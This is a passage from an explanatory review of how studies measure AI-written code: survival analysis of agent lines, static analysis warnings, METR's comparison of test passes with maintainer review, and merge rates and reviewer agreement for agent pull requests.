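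To trace a defect, researchers start from a bug fix and look up the earlier commit that wrote the lines it changed. They first have to pick out the bug fixes from thousands of commits, usually by words in the commit messages. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, shows how this can go wrong. A rule that took "auth" as a sign of security work also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages. The error classed about 30% of changes to agent code as preventive work, against 19% for human code. When the rule matched only whole words, both shares were about 4%.

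Many studies count static analysis warnings instead. A static analyser scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, so researchers can apply it to every commit in a project. Some of its warnings are false alarms, and it misses many real bugs. Static analysers often measure code complexity too. For example, SonarQube's cognitive complexity score rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones.

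### Why recent code can't show long survival

It is too early to know whether code merged last week will last six months. Counting it as having lasted makes new code look durable, which tends to favor AI-written code because it is often newer than the human code beside it.

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses each line only for the period in which researchers could observe it. It divides time into steps and multiplies the shares that survive each one:

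survival = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

Here n is the number of unchanged lines still under observation at each step, and d is the number that change during it. Suppose developers change 10 of 100 lines in the first month after the merge. Of the other 90 lines, 50 are only a month old when the study ends, so they drop out. In the second month, developers change 4 of the remaining 40. The estimated two-month survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 50 dropped lines as survivors would give 86%.

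Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of lines from AI agents and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged, but the agent lines were younger and had had less time to change. When the researchers compared lines of the same age in the same repository, adjusting for file type, agent lines changed at 1.11 times the rate of human lines. The interval, from 0.85 to 1.45, includes 1, so the result is consistent with no difference.

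The 1.11 is a hazard ratio. It compares the chance that a line written by an agent changes on a given day with the chance for one written by a human, among lines that have lasted until that day. A value above 1 means agent code changes sooner.

Requiring a longer follow-up creates another problem, because it means dropping the newest PRs. Rahman and colleagues required at least eight months of follow-up for code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks. This removed 62% of Devin's lines, and the hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio was still 1.72 when the researchers followed the same reduced set of PRs for only five months, so the extra months of observation didn't cause the rise.

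### Why deleted code is not always bad code

Developers delete code when they no longer need a temporary switch, or when they have learned from a quick first version what to build. They also change good code to add features. Code can survive because nobody uses it or nobody understands it well enough to change it.

After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about a quarter of the commits that changed the code they followed were defect fixes. The share was nearly the same for agent-written and human-written code. Among edits that changed a line's content, 19% altered only the spacing.

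Even changes made soon after a merge can be planned. When Devin changed its own code, it usually did so within three days. The researchers read 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original work, either finishing the same feature or moving on to the next in a series of similar PRs. A two-week churn measure would count all 14 against the agent.

Survival is therefore most useful when a study also records why the code changed, because a line replaced to fix a bug counts against the original change in a way that a line replaced to add a feature does not.

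### Defects per what?

Suppose a company's ten developers merge 100 PRs a month before they get an AI tool and 200 afterwards. PR length falls from 100 lines to 80, and the number of defects rises from 10 to 16.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs merged | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Lines added | 10,000 | 16,000 | +60% |
| Defects | 10 | 16 | +60% |
| Defects per PR | 0.10 | 0.08 | −20% |
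| Defects per developer | 1.0 | 1.6 | +60% |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The company could truthfully report that quality improved, worsened or stayed the same. Defects per PR and defects per developer diverge here, much as the share of PRs reverted and the reverts per developer did at the company that doubled its PRs. Measuring defects per line compares equal lengths of code, but it makes long-winded code look better. If people could have written the same features in 12,000 lines instead of 16,000, defects for the same functionality have risen by a third, although the rate per line is unchanged.

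Survival studies have to make a similar choice between giving each line equal weight and giving each PR equal weight. *Will It Survive?* gives an invented example of 100 PRs. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody ever changes. The share of code that changed is 91% when weighted by line and 1% when weighted by PR.

In the data Rahman and colleagues analyzed, a single PR contained 42% of all the lines from Devin, and developers changed very few of them. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every PR did, and 1.56 when they counted blocks of consecutive lines instead. Given their uncertainty, the three estimates don't clearly differ from one another, but reporting only one could easily suggest a direction that the data don't support.

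### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured output and code quality in the same projects. An earlier version was titled *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*. Hao He also led the study of the company that set out to double its PRs.

The researchers searched GitHub for files that give instructions to Cursor and treated the first commit of such a file as the date a project adopted the tool. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had three contributors.

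For comparison, the researchers chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. They matched these to the adopting projects on programming language and six months of earlier activity, so that fast-growing projects were compared with other fast-growing projects. They then used the imputation estimator of Borusyak and colleagues to estimate each adopting project's outcomes without Cursor.

Commits were 55% above the prediction in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second. Lines added peaked at several times the predicted level. After two months, neither measure was significantly higher than predicted. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added averaged 29% above the prediction, and commits averaged 3% above it, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

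The changes in quality lasted longer. On average, static analysis warnings were 30% higher and total complexity 42% higher, and both stayed up through the six months the researchers plotted. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

Warnings and complexity are both totals for the whole codebase, so they can rise simply because there is more code. He and colleagues used a second model to track how codebase size, warnings and complexity changed together from month to month. Once the model allowed for the growth of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The extra warnings in projects that used Cursor were mostly due to their having more code. The main model also adjusts for lines of code, but in a different way, so the 30% and 42% increases can't be neatly separated into the effects of growth and of worse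 code. The 9% figure is the better guide to whether the code itself became harder to follow.

He et al. propose that this extra complexity later slowed the projects down. In their second model, a 1% rise in complexity is associated with about 0.7% fewer lines added the next month. At that rate, a 42% rise would reduce lines added by roughly 22%, far too little to cancel a gain of several hundred percent. They agree that complexity alone probably can't explain why the speedup faded.

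Developers may have stopped using Cursor. The instruction file shows only that somebody tried the tool. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, output remained higher. This supports the explanation, although developers are also more likely to edit those files when they are busy with the project.

The Cursor study's results may not carry over to companies, because volunteers can drop a tool whenever it frustrates them and small projects often have little review. Microsoft's engineers still merged more PRs four months after they started using command-line agents. The Cursor study also covers tools from 2024 and 2025, before agents improved greatly in 2026.

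### How long agent-written code lasts

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* compares whole projects, so it doesn't identify which lines AI wrote. Agents that open their own PRs leave clearer marks, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a bot account as the author. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) used these marks to collect about 91,000 PRs from five agents. They also collected 21,000 PRs from people, and all the PRs dated from June to August 2025. They checked the merged code after three days, one week and three weeks.

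Agent-written code had more churn than human-written code. Human commits were also more likely than commits by any of the five agents to keep every line they added, though the differences were small.

Popescu and colleagues calculate churn as the number of new or altered lines in the same files, divided by all the lines changed. This includes lines added next to the original ones, so a file that is still growing has high churn even if nobody changes the agent's code.

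Their survival measure depends on size. If each line has a 0.1% chance of changing within three weeks, a commit of 60 lines has a 94% chance of keeping all of them, and a commit of 376 lines has a 69% chance. The median PR was 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code, counting both added and deleted lines. Size can't be the whole explanation, because PRs from OpenAI's Codex were about as small as those from people.

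The agents also contributed to different kinds of repositories than people did. About 75% of Codex's PRs went to repositories with no stars, compared with 40% of the PRs from people. A new personal project may change quickly no matter who writes the code.

Rahman and colleagues used a similar design on their own dataset of 2,794 merged PRs from 215 more established repositories. After three weeks, 82% of lines from Claude Code were unchanged, as were 89% from Devin, 92% from humans, 93% from Codex and 96% from Copilot. When the researchers compared agents only with people working in the same repository, the differences disappeared for every agent except Copilot, whose code lasted longer.

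The result also depends on how long a study follows the code. In the first month after a merge, lines written by agents were changed slightly sooner than lines written by humans. The survival curves crossed after about 45 to 60 days, and for most of the following months more of the agents' code was still intact. A three-week study and a six-month study of the same code could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which code lasts longer.

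Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of their analysis, half for Devin and half for the agents that developers supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

| Result compared with human code | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted longer | 24 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 19 | 40 |
| Changed sooner | 1 | 3 |

For these counts, the researchers treated each repository, rather than each line, as an independent observation, because one commit can reformat thousands of lines at once. When they treated lines as independent, their confidence intervals for Devin became about 50 times too narrow. Of the 22 versions that compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories, 15 showed Devin's code changing sooner when lines were treated as independent, compared with 3 when repositories were.

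The 40 inconclusive results for Devin don't show that its code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within repositories would reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. For the supervised agents, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that developers don't quickly discard the agents' code. The evidence that this code is good is weaker, because developers choose which jobs to give an agent. Copilot accounts for most of the difference, and it may have received work in parts of the code that change less often.

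Xia and Miller have newer data and looked at the reasons for each change. Agent lines and human lines changed at similar overall rates, but bug fixes and other corrections replaced agent lines at 1.49 times the human rate (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Very few lines in either group needed a fix, though. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

This is the best evidence in these studies that agent code needs more repair, and it depends on correctly identifying which commits are corrections. Xia and Miller's labels agreed very well with a researcher's labels on 100 commits. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their older data, they got a ratio of 0.68 when they labeled commits using keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

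How soon agent code changed, relative to human code, varied widely between projects. It changed sooner in projects that merged more PRs without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed PRs was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. Reviewers may be catching bad agent code before it merges, but projects that skip review probably differ in other ways. Xia and Miller examined six project characteristics, which together explained only 6% of the variation.

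Some of the human code in these comparisons was written with AI help. Rahman and colleagues found visible signs of AI in about 5.5% of the PRs that their dataset listed as human, and code pasted from a chatbot usually leaves no sign. Google's 2025 DORA report on software delivery put AI adoption at 90%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. If much of the human code had AI help, the real difference between code written with and without AI could be larger than any of these studies found.

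### Warnings that stay in the code

Survival is a bad outcome when a study tracks faults. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysers on the code just before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. It attributed a warning to the AI if the warning appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed. It then checked whether the same warning was still present in the latest version of the project.

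The AI commits introduced 484,366 issues. Most (89%) were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Some were more serious. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, so the program failed when it reached that line. The fault stayed in the repository for more than three weeks before a maintainer fixed it.

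Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still present in the latest version. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot, because the figure combines issues from 2024, which had two years to disappear, with issues from early 2026, which had only weeks. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this problem. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted the whole file, or if the code around it changed so much that the researchers could no longer match it.

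Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits in the study introduced at least one issue, depending on the assistant, but the researchers didn't run the same test on human commits. Their results show that AI-written faults remain in real projects, but not that AI leaves more of them than people do.

Xia and Miller did make that comparison for security warnings. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per line of source code as people did, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. Because these are rates per line, the agents' larger output alone doesn't explain the difference. If agents also write more lines for the same feature, the difference per feature would be even larger.

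### Who does the repairs

An average for a whole team can hide a shift in work from one group to another. Xu and colleagues studied this in open source, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* summarises their finding as maintenance falling to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. Less experienced developers could then record more output with AI while the people who check and repair their code have less time to write their own. A study that counts only the less experienced developers' PRs would report a gain and miss the reviewers' lost coding time.

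People still do most of the later work on agent-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that human developers made 88% of the commits that changed it, or 84% if commits whose messages name an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's. But Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. They counted lines instead of commits, and a single large rewrite by an agent replaces many lines. They also chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them until May 2026, so agents may have taken over more of the maintenance by then.

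When agents had written a larger share of a project's code, human commits in the following month were also more likely to be corrections. The odds were about 9% higher when the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher. The agents may not be the cause, because a fast-growing project could have both more agent code and more bugs.

An experiment can remove some of these doubts, because developers don't choose which code AI helps to write. In Borg's experiment, which found a 30.7% time saving, other developers later extended the code, and the results showed no maintainability penalty for code written with AI help. This is good evidence that AI-assisted code isn't inevitably harder for the next person to work with.

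Borg's result is compatible with the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found. Borg tested assistants that respond to a developer who guides the work throughout, whereas an agent may write a whole PR that nobody reads closely. Extending a piece of code once also can't reveal problems that build up over hundreds of changes to the same repository.

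## Asking reviewers whether the work is acceptable

Someone has to accept code into a project before it can last or fail there. Researchers can measure acceptance by the merge rate, which is the share of pull requests (PRs) that real projects merged, or they can collect new judgments from reviewers.

A merge rate reflects people's decisions about their own project, where a bad decision affects them. It is also easy to calculate for tens of thousands of PRs, but it controls for very little. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, reviewers usually know who wrote the code, and some projects are much stricter than others.

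When researchers collect judgments for a study, they can give several agents the same issues, send the results to the same reviewers and hide which agent wrote each one. A difference between agents then can't be due to easier tasks or a more lenient project. But the reviewers won't have to maintain the code, so they may be stricter or more relaxed than usual.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

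METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares automated tests with a full review of the same work. METR took 18 issues from two repositories in its first developer trial, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, then attempted the issues on its own.

The tests came from the maintainers' solutions, and the agent couldn't see them. Its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, with an interval from 19% to 57%. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of problem. None of the 15 attempts was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

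| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one of the four, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji made of several characters. The function worked, but the agent had added redundant checks and ignored an existing function that did part of the job, and its tests and documentation fell short of the project's standards. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

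The average estimated repair time was 42 minutes for all 15 attempts and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. These are rough guesses, because nobody carried out the repairs.

The sample is also tiny. If half the attempts that pass the tests were mergeable, a reviewer would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR adds that both repositories have very high standards for tests and documentation, and that a better-equipped agent might have done better.

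### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench solutions

METR fixed several of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. The PRs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

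METR didn't tell the maintainers which PRs came from AI, and it mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest solutions, so the larger gap may reflect that person's standards.

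Maintainers rejected solutions that had passed the tests mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the issue. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

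The maintainers rated how close each PR was to being mergeable, rather than estimating repair times. Even when METR counted every PR more than 80% of the way there as a success, the scores were about half the test scores. Fussiness over small details therefore can't explain most of the gap.

METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But the agents were also at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the remaining problems, and doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

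### From benchmark scores to gains on real work

A team whose agent scores 60% on a benchmark should expect to merge fewer than 60% of the agent's solutions. For the models in METR's study, the share would have been closer to 30%. METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when its solutions were judged by tests and 8 minutes when they were judged by maintainers. Both figures involve some extrapolation because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

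Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of them.

Even a perfect measure of mergeability wouldn't measure the time saved, which also depends on how long it takes to fix code that isn't mergeable. The tasks in METR's 2025 comparison took about 78 minutes by hand. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing the agent and reading its code, and the code isn't mergeable as it stands. If repairs take 26 minutes, the task takes 46 minutes in total, 41% less than by hand. If repairs take 48 minutes, the saving falls to 13%. If the developer discards the agent's code and does the task by hand, the total is 98 minutes, 26%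 more than without the agent.

A merge rate of zero can therefore occur with either a speedup or a slowdown. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI. The repairs may have taken longer than METR's researchers guessed, or writing instructions and recovering from false starts may have used up the time saved. METR says only that the gap between tests and review makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

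### How far reviewers agree

A reviewer's verdict is less useful if another qualified reviewer would have given the opposite one. The simplest check is to have two reviewers judge the same work and count how often they agree, but they would sometimes agree by chance.

Take two reviewers, Ana and Ben, who judge the same 100 PRs. They both accept 40 and both reject 30. Ana alone accepts another 20, and Ben alone accepts another 10. They agree on 70%. Ana accepts 60% overall and Ben 50%, so if each had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

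κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports on two raters who judged whether 150 automatic checks correctly captured projects' rules. They agreed on 94% of their verdicts, but κ was only 0.72 because both raters accepted most of the checks and would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance.

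Narrow questions are easier to agree on. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), annotators judged only whether code changes were correct, and the average κ between pairs of annotators was 0.69. A decision to merge also depends on taste and on plans for the project. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a change to the Qt project that one reviewer approved with the highest score and another blocked with the lowest because it didn't cover enough. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing. A month later, the developer abandoned the change and never submitted another to that part of Qt.

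METR's 68% can't be converted into a useful κ because the projects had merged all 47 of the human solutions. The sample shows how often maintainers reject work that others accepted, but not how often they accept work that others would reject. Dividing an acceptance rate by 68% gives the share of good solutions only if maintainers never accept bad ones. If they accept 68% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the solutions were good, whereas the division gives 50%.

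The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 solutions. Its interval is roughly 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The baseline affects the size of the gap but not the main finding, since the gap was even larger before adjustment.

### Hiding who wrote the code

Reviewers may judge the same code differently if they know that AI helped write it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. Random labels described the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not.

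The AI label made almost no difference. It lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale (interval −0.13 to 0.06). The senior label raised those ratings by 0.18 and ratings of the code by 0.15.

Other studies have found that reviewers penalize engineers for using AI. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, which may be why no penalty appeared there.

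Some participants may also have missed the label, which was part of a short message describing the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in 12% of their feedback on code with the AI label and 3% on other code, so at least some noticed it. The label said a person had used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to PRs that an agent opens itself. An older study by Huang and colleagues found that engineers rejected more patches when a label attributed them to a machine.

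Hiding the author is still a sensible precaution, and the Microsoft result is a good reason to hide seniority as well. But hiding the author doesn't always work. METR's maintainers could have recognised an old solution from their own project, or guessed from the style that an AI had written the code. Researchers can't remove that style without changing the code they want reviewed.

### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

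Much of the research on real merge decisions uses AIDev, a public dataset of PRs that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 PRs in AIDev, all from projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71% of these PRs.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, started from the same dataset but studied only Python projects, collected newer PRs up to November 2025, and left out PRs that were still open. The projects merged 77% of 9,428 agent PRs and about 85% of PRs from people.

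Each agent's merge rate depends heavily on which PRs a study includes. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) started with the same 33,596 PRs as Ehsani and colleagues, but kept only the 7,156 that were closed, had a review or comment from someone other than the creator, and came from projects with permissive licences. The table shows the share merged under each approach.

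| Agent | All PRs (Ehsani) | Closed PRs with a review or comment (Pinna) | Closed PRs, Python only (Mazloomzadeh) | Python only, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 78% | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% | 54% | 64% |
| Copilot | 43% | 68% | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 54% | 62% | 38% | 43% |

Copilot's merge rate is 43% when every unmerged PR counts as a failure, and 68% with Pinna and colleagues' filters. The last column gives a model's estimate of each agent's merge rate in a typical repository. This lowers Codex's rate from 90% to 74%, which suggests that many of Codex's PRs went to projects that merge nearly everything. Claude Code ranks highest, but its lead over Codex isn't statistically significant, and it had only 219 PRs.

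Merge rates also vary with the type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of documentation PRs, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. In the Python projects, changes to licences, access tokens and files such as images had the highest merge rates, while work on integrating language models or evaluating machine-learning models had some of the lowest.

An agent can therefore look better because people give it easier jobs. At the rates above, an agent whose PRs were 80% documentation and 20% bug fixes would have a merge rate of 80%. With the shares reversed, its rate would be 68%. In real data, Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged a larger share of Devin's test-writing PRs than of Codex's (65% against 60%), although Codex had a much higher merge rate overall.

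Task type doesn't explain all of the differences, though. Among bug fixes alone, projects merged 82% of Codex's PRs and 42% of Copilot's in Ehsani and colleagues' data. Codex may have written better fixes, but merge rates also depend on how people use an agent. If developers check one agent's code privately and open a PR only when they like it, while another agent opens a PR for every attempt, the first agent will have a higher merge rate even if the code is equally good.

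### What merges and rejections leave unclear

Many PRs go unmerged without a reviewer judging their code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged PRs by hand and found that 38% had closed without any meaningful human response. Another 23% duplicated other PRs, and 17% failed the project's automatic checks. Reviewers had called the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases, about 6%.

Agreement between the two researchers who sorted these PRs rose from a κ of 0.55 to 0.91 after they discussed their disagreements and revised the categories. The higher figure shows that the researchers had learned to apply the same definitions, but not that two maintainers would independently give the same reason for closing a PR.

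A merge can be just as hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent PRs meant to speed up software. The researchers reran 30 of the merged changes and found that 18 achieved the claimed speedup, three achieved a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to run, six achieved the claimed speedup.

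The projects' decisions had more to do with their history with agents. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the project's merge rate for other agent PRs. PRs that included tests weren't accepted more often. Maintainers may have learned which agents to trust, or some projects may simply approve almost everything. Reviewers can't see performance improvements by reading the code, so these results probably overstate the problem for ordinary bug fixes.

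Merged work may also need repair later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent PRs and found that their odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human PRs in the same repositories.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

A merge is weak evidence of quality if nobody read the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent PRs in the AIDev data. Only software had reviewed another 23%, and people had helped review the remaining 16%. Similarly, at the company that doubled its PRs, automated review grew as human review declined.

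The 16% overstates how neglected agent PRs are relative to human PRs, because many of the agent PRs came from projects with no human PRs in the dataset. In repositories with both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30% of agent PRs and 31% of human PRs. Among reviewed PRs, however, 8% of those from agents had comments exclusively from people, compared with 25% of those from humans.

On agent PRs, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human PRs. A person may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully or may just be passing on an error message, and counting human comments as review doesn't distinguish between the two.

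Duma and colleagues caution that a maintainer can read a PR and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. They also counted a brief note of approval as human review, though the person who wrote it may not have read the code carefully. Their figures therefore measure only visible review activity.

The lack of recorded review was partly specific to the early months of agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) used a different sample of projects and found that the share of agent PRs without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. The share for human PRs was about 14%.

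Human reviewers still seem to give agent code somewhat less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects for AI research and development until June 2026. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of PRs without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted PRs was typically 8 percentage points lower. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted PRs and 46% on the others. Longer PRs could explain some of that decline, since the same number of comments on twice as many lines gives half the rate.

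## Measuring value when AI changes which tasks get done

A pull request (PR) can pass review and stay in the codebase for years without being worth much. Reviewers decide whether a change is good enough to merge, but seldom whether it was the best use of the developer's time. That question matters more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, because developers then do more of those tasks.

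### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done, and it depends on which tasks we count. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note that METR published in May 2026, describe a person with a fixed number of hours, T. Each unit of a task takes t hours. The person chooses how many units x of each task to do, so that the total value u is as high as possible within T. AI changes the hours per unit from t⁰ to t¹, and the best list of tasks changes from x⁰ (the old tasks) to x¹ (the new tasks). With Σ as the sum over all tasks, the model has three measures of uplift:

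uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ ÷ Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ ÷ Σ t¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) ÷ u(x⁰)

Suppose the old list is the tasks a person would do without AI, and the new list is the tasks they do with it. Uplift on old tasks is the time the old list takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new list, which may include work the person would never have attempted without AI. Uplift in value is the value of the new list relative to the old one. Under certain assumptions, it is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks.

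An accompanying note by METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing PRs. Each document or PR takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a PR but doesn't help with documents.

| | Documents | PRs | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33, and uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. The note defines value as the square root of documents × PRs, so the engineer needs some of both to produce any value. By this measure, value rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

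With AI, the old tasks take 6 hours, so in an 8-hour day the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of each. If value grows in proportion, that day is worth 1.33 times the old one. The engineer will choose a different mix of tasks only if it is worth at least as much, so 1.33 is the lower limit for the ratio of new value to old.

The upper limit follows from what the engineer could have done before AI. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of them in 8 hours and produced two-thirds of the new value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so it must have been worth at least that much. The new value is therefore at most 1.5 times the old value.

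Economists know this result from price indices, where it dates to a 1924 paper by Konüs. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the estimate of how much better off they are depends on whether it uses their old shopping basket or their new one.

The more AI changes the relative time that tasks take, the further apart the limits are. Suppose an engineer's PR takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Three studies of this engineer could correctly report different gains: 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The formula based on Amdahl's law that converts coding time into weekly output keeps the mix of work fixed, so it gives the 67%.

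### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of months, so the uplift on new tasks was very large. But the author had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth months of work. We can infer only that each app was worth more than the minutes it took and less than the months it would once have taken.

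A few such tasks can dominate a measurement of time saved. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, that is 4 hours instead of 120. Even if AI doesn't speed up the work done in the other 36 hours, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. But if the website is worth about as much as 4 hours of the person's normal work, the uplift in value is about 1.

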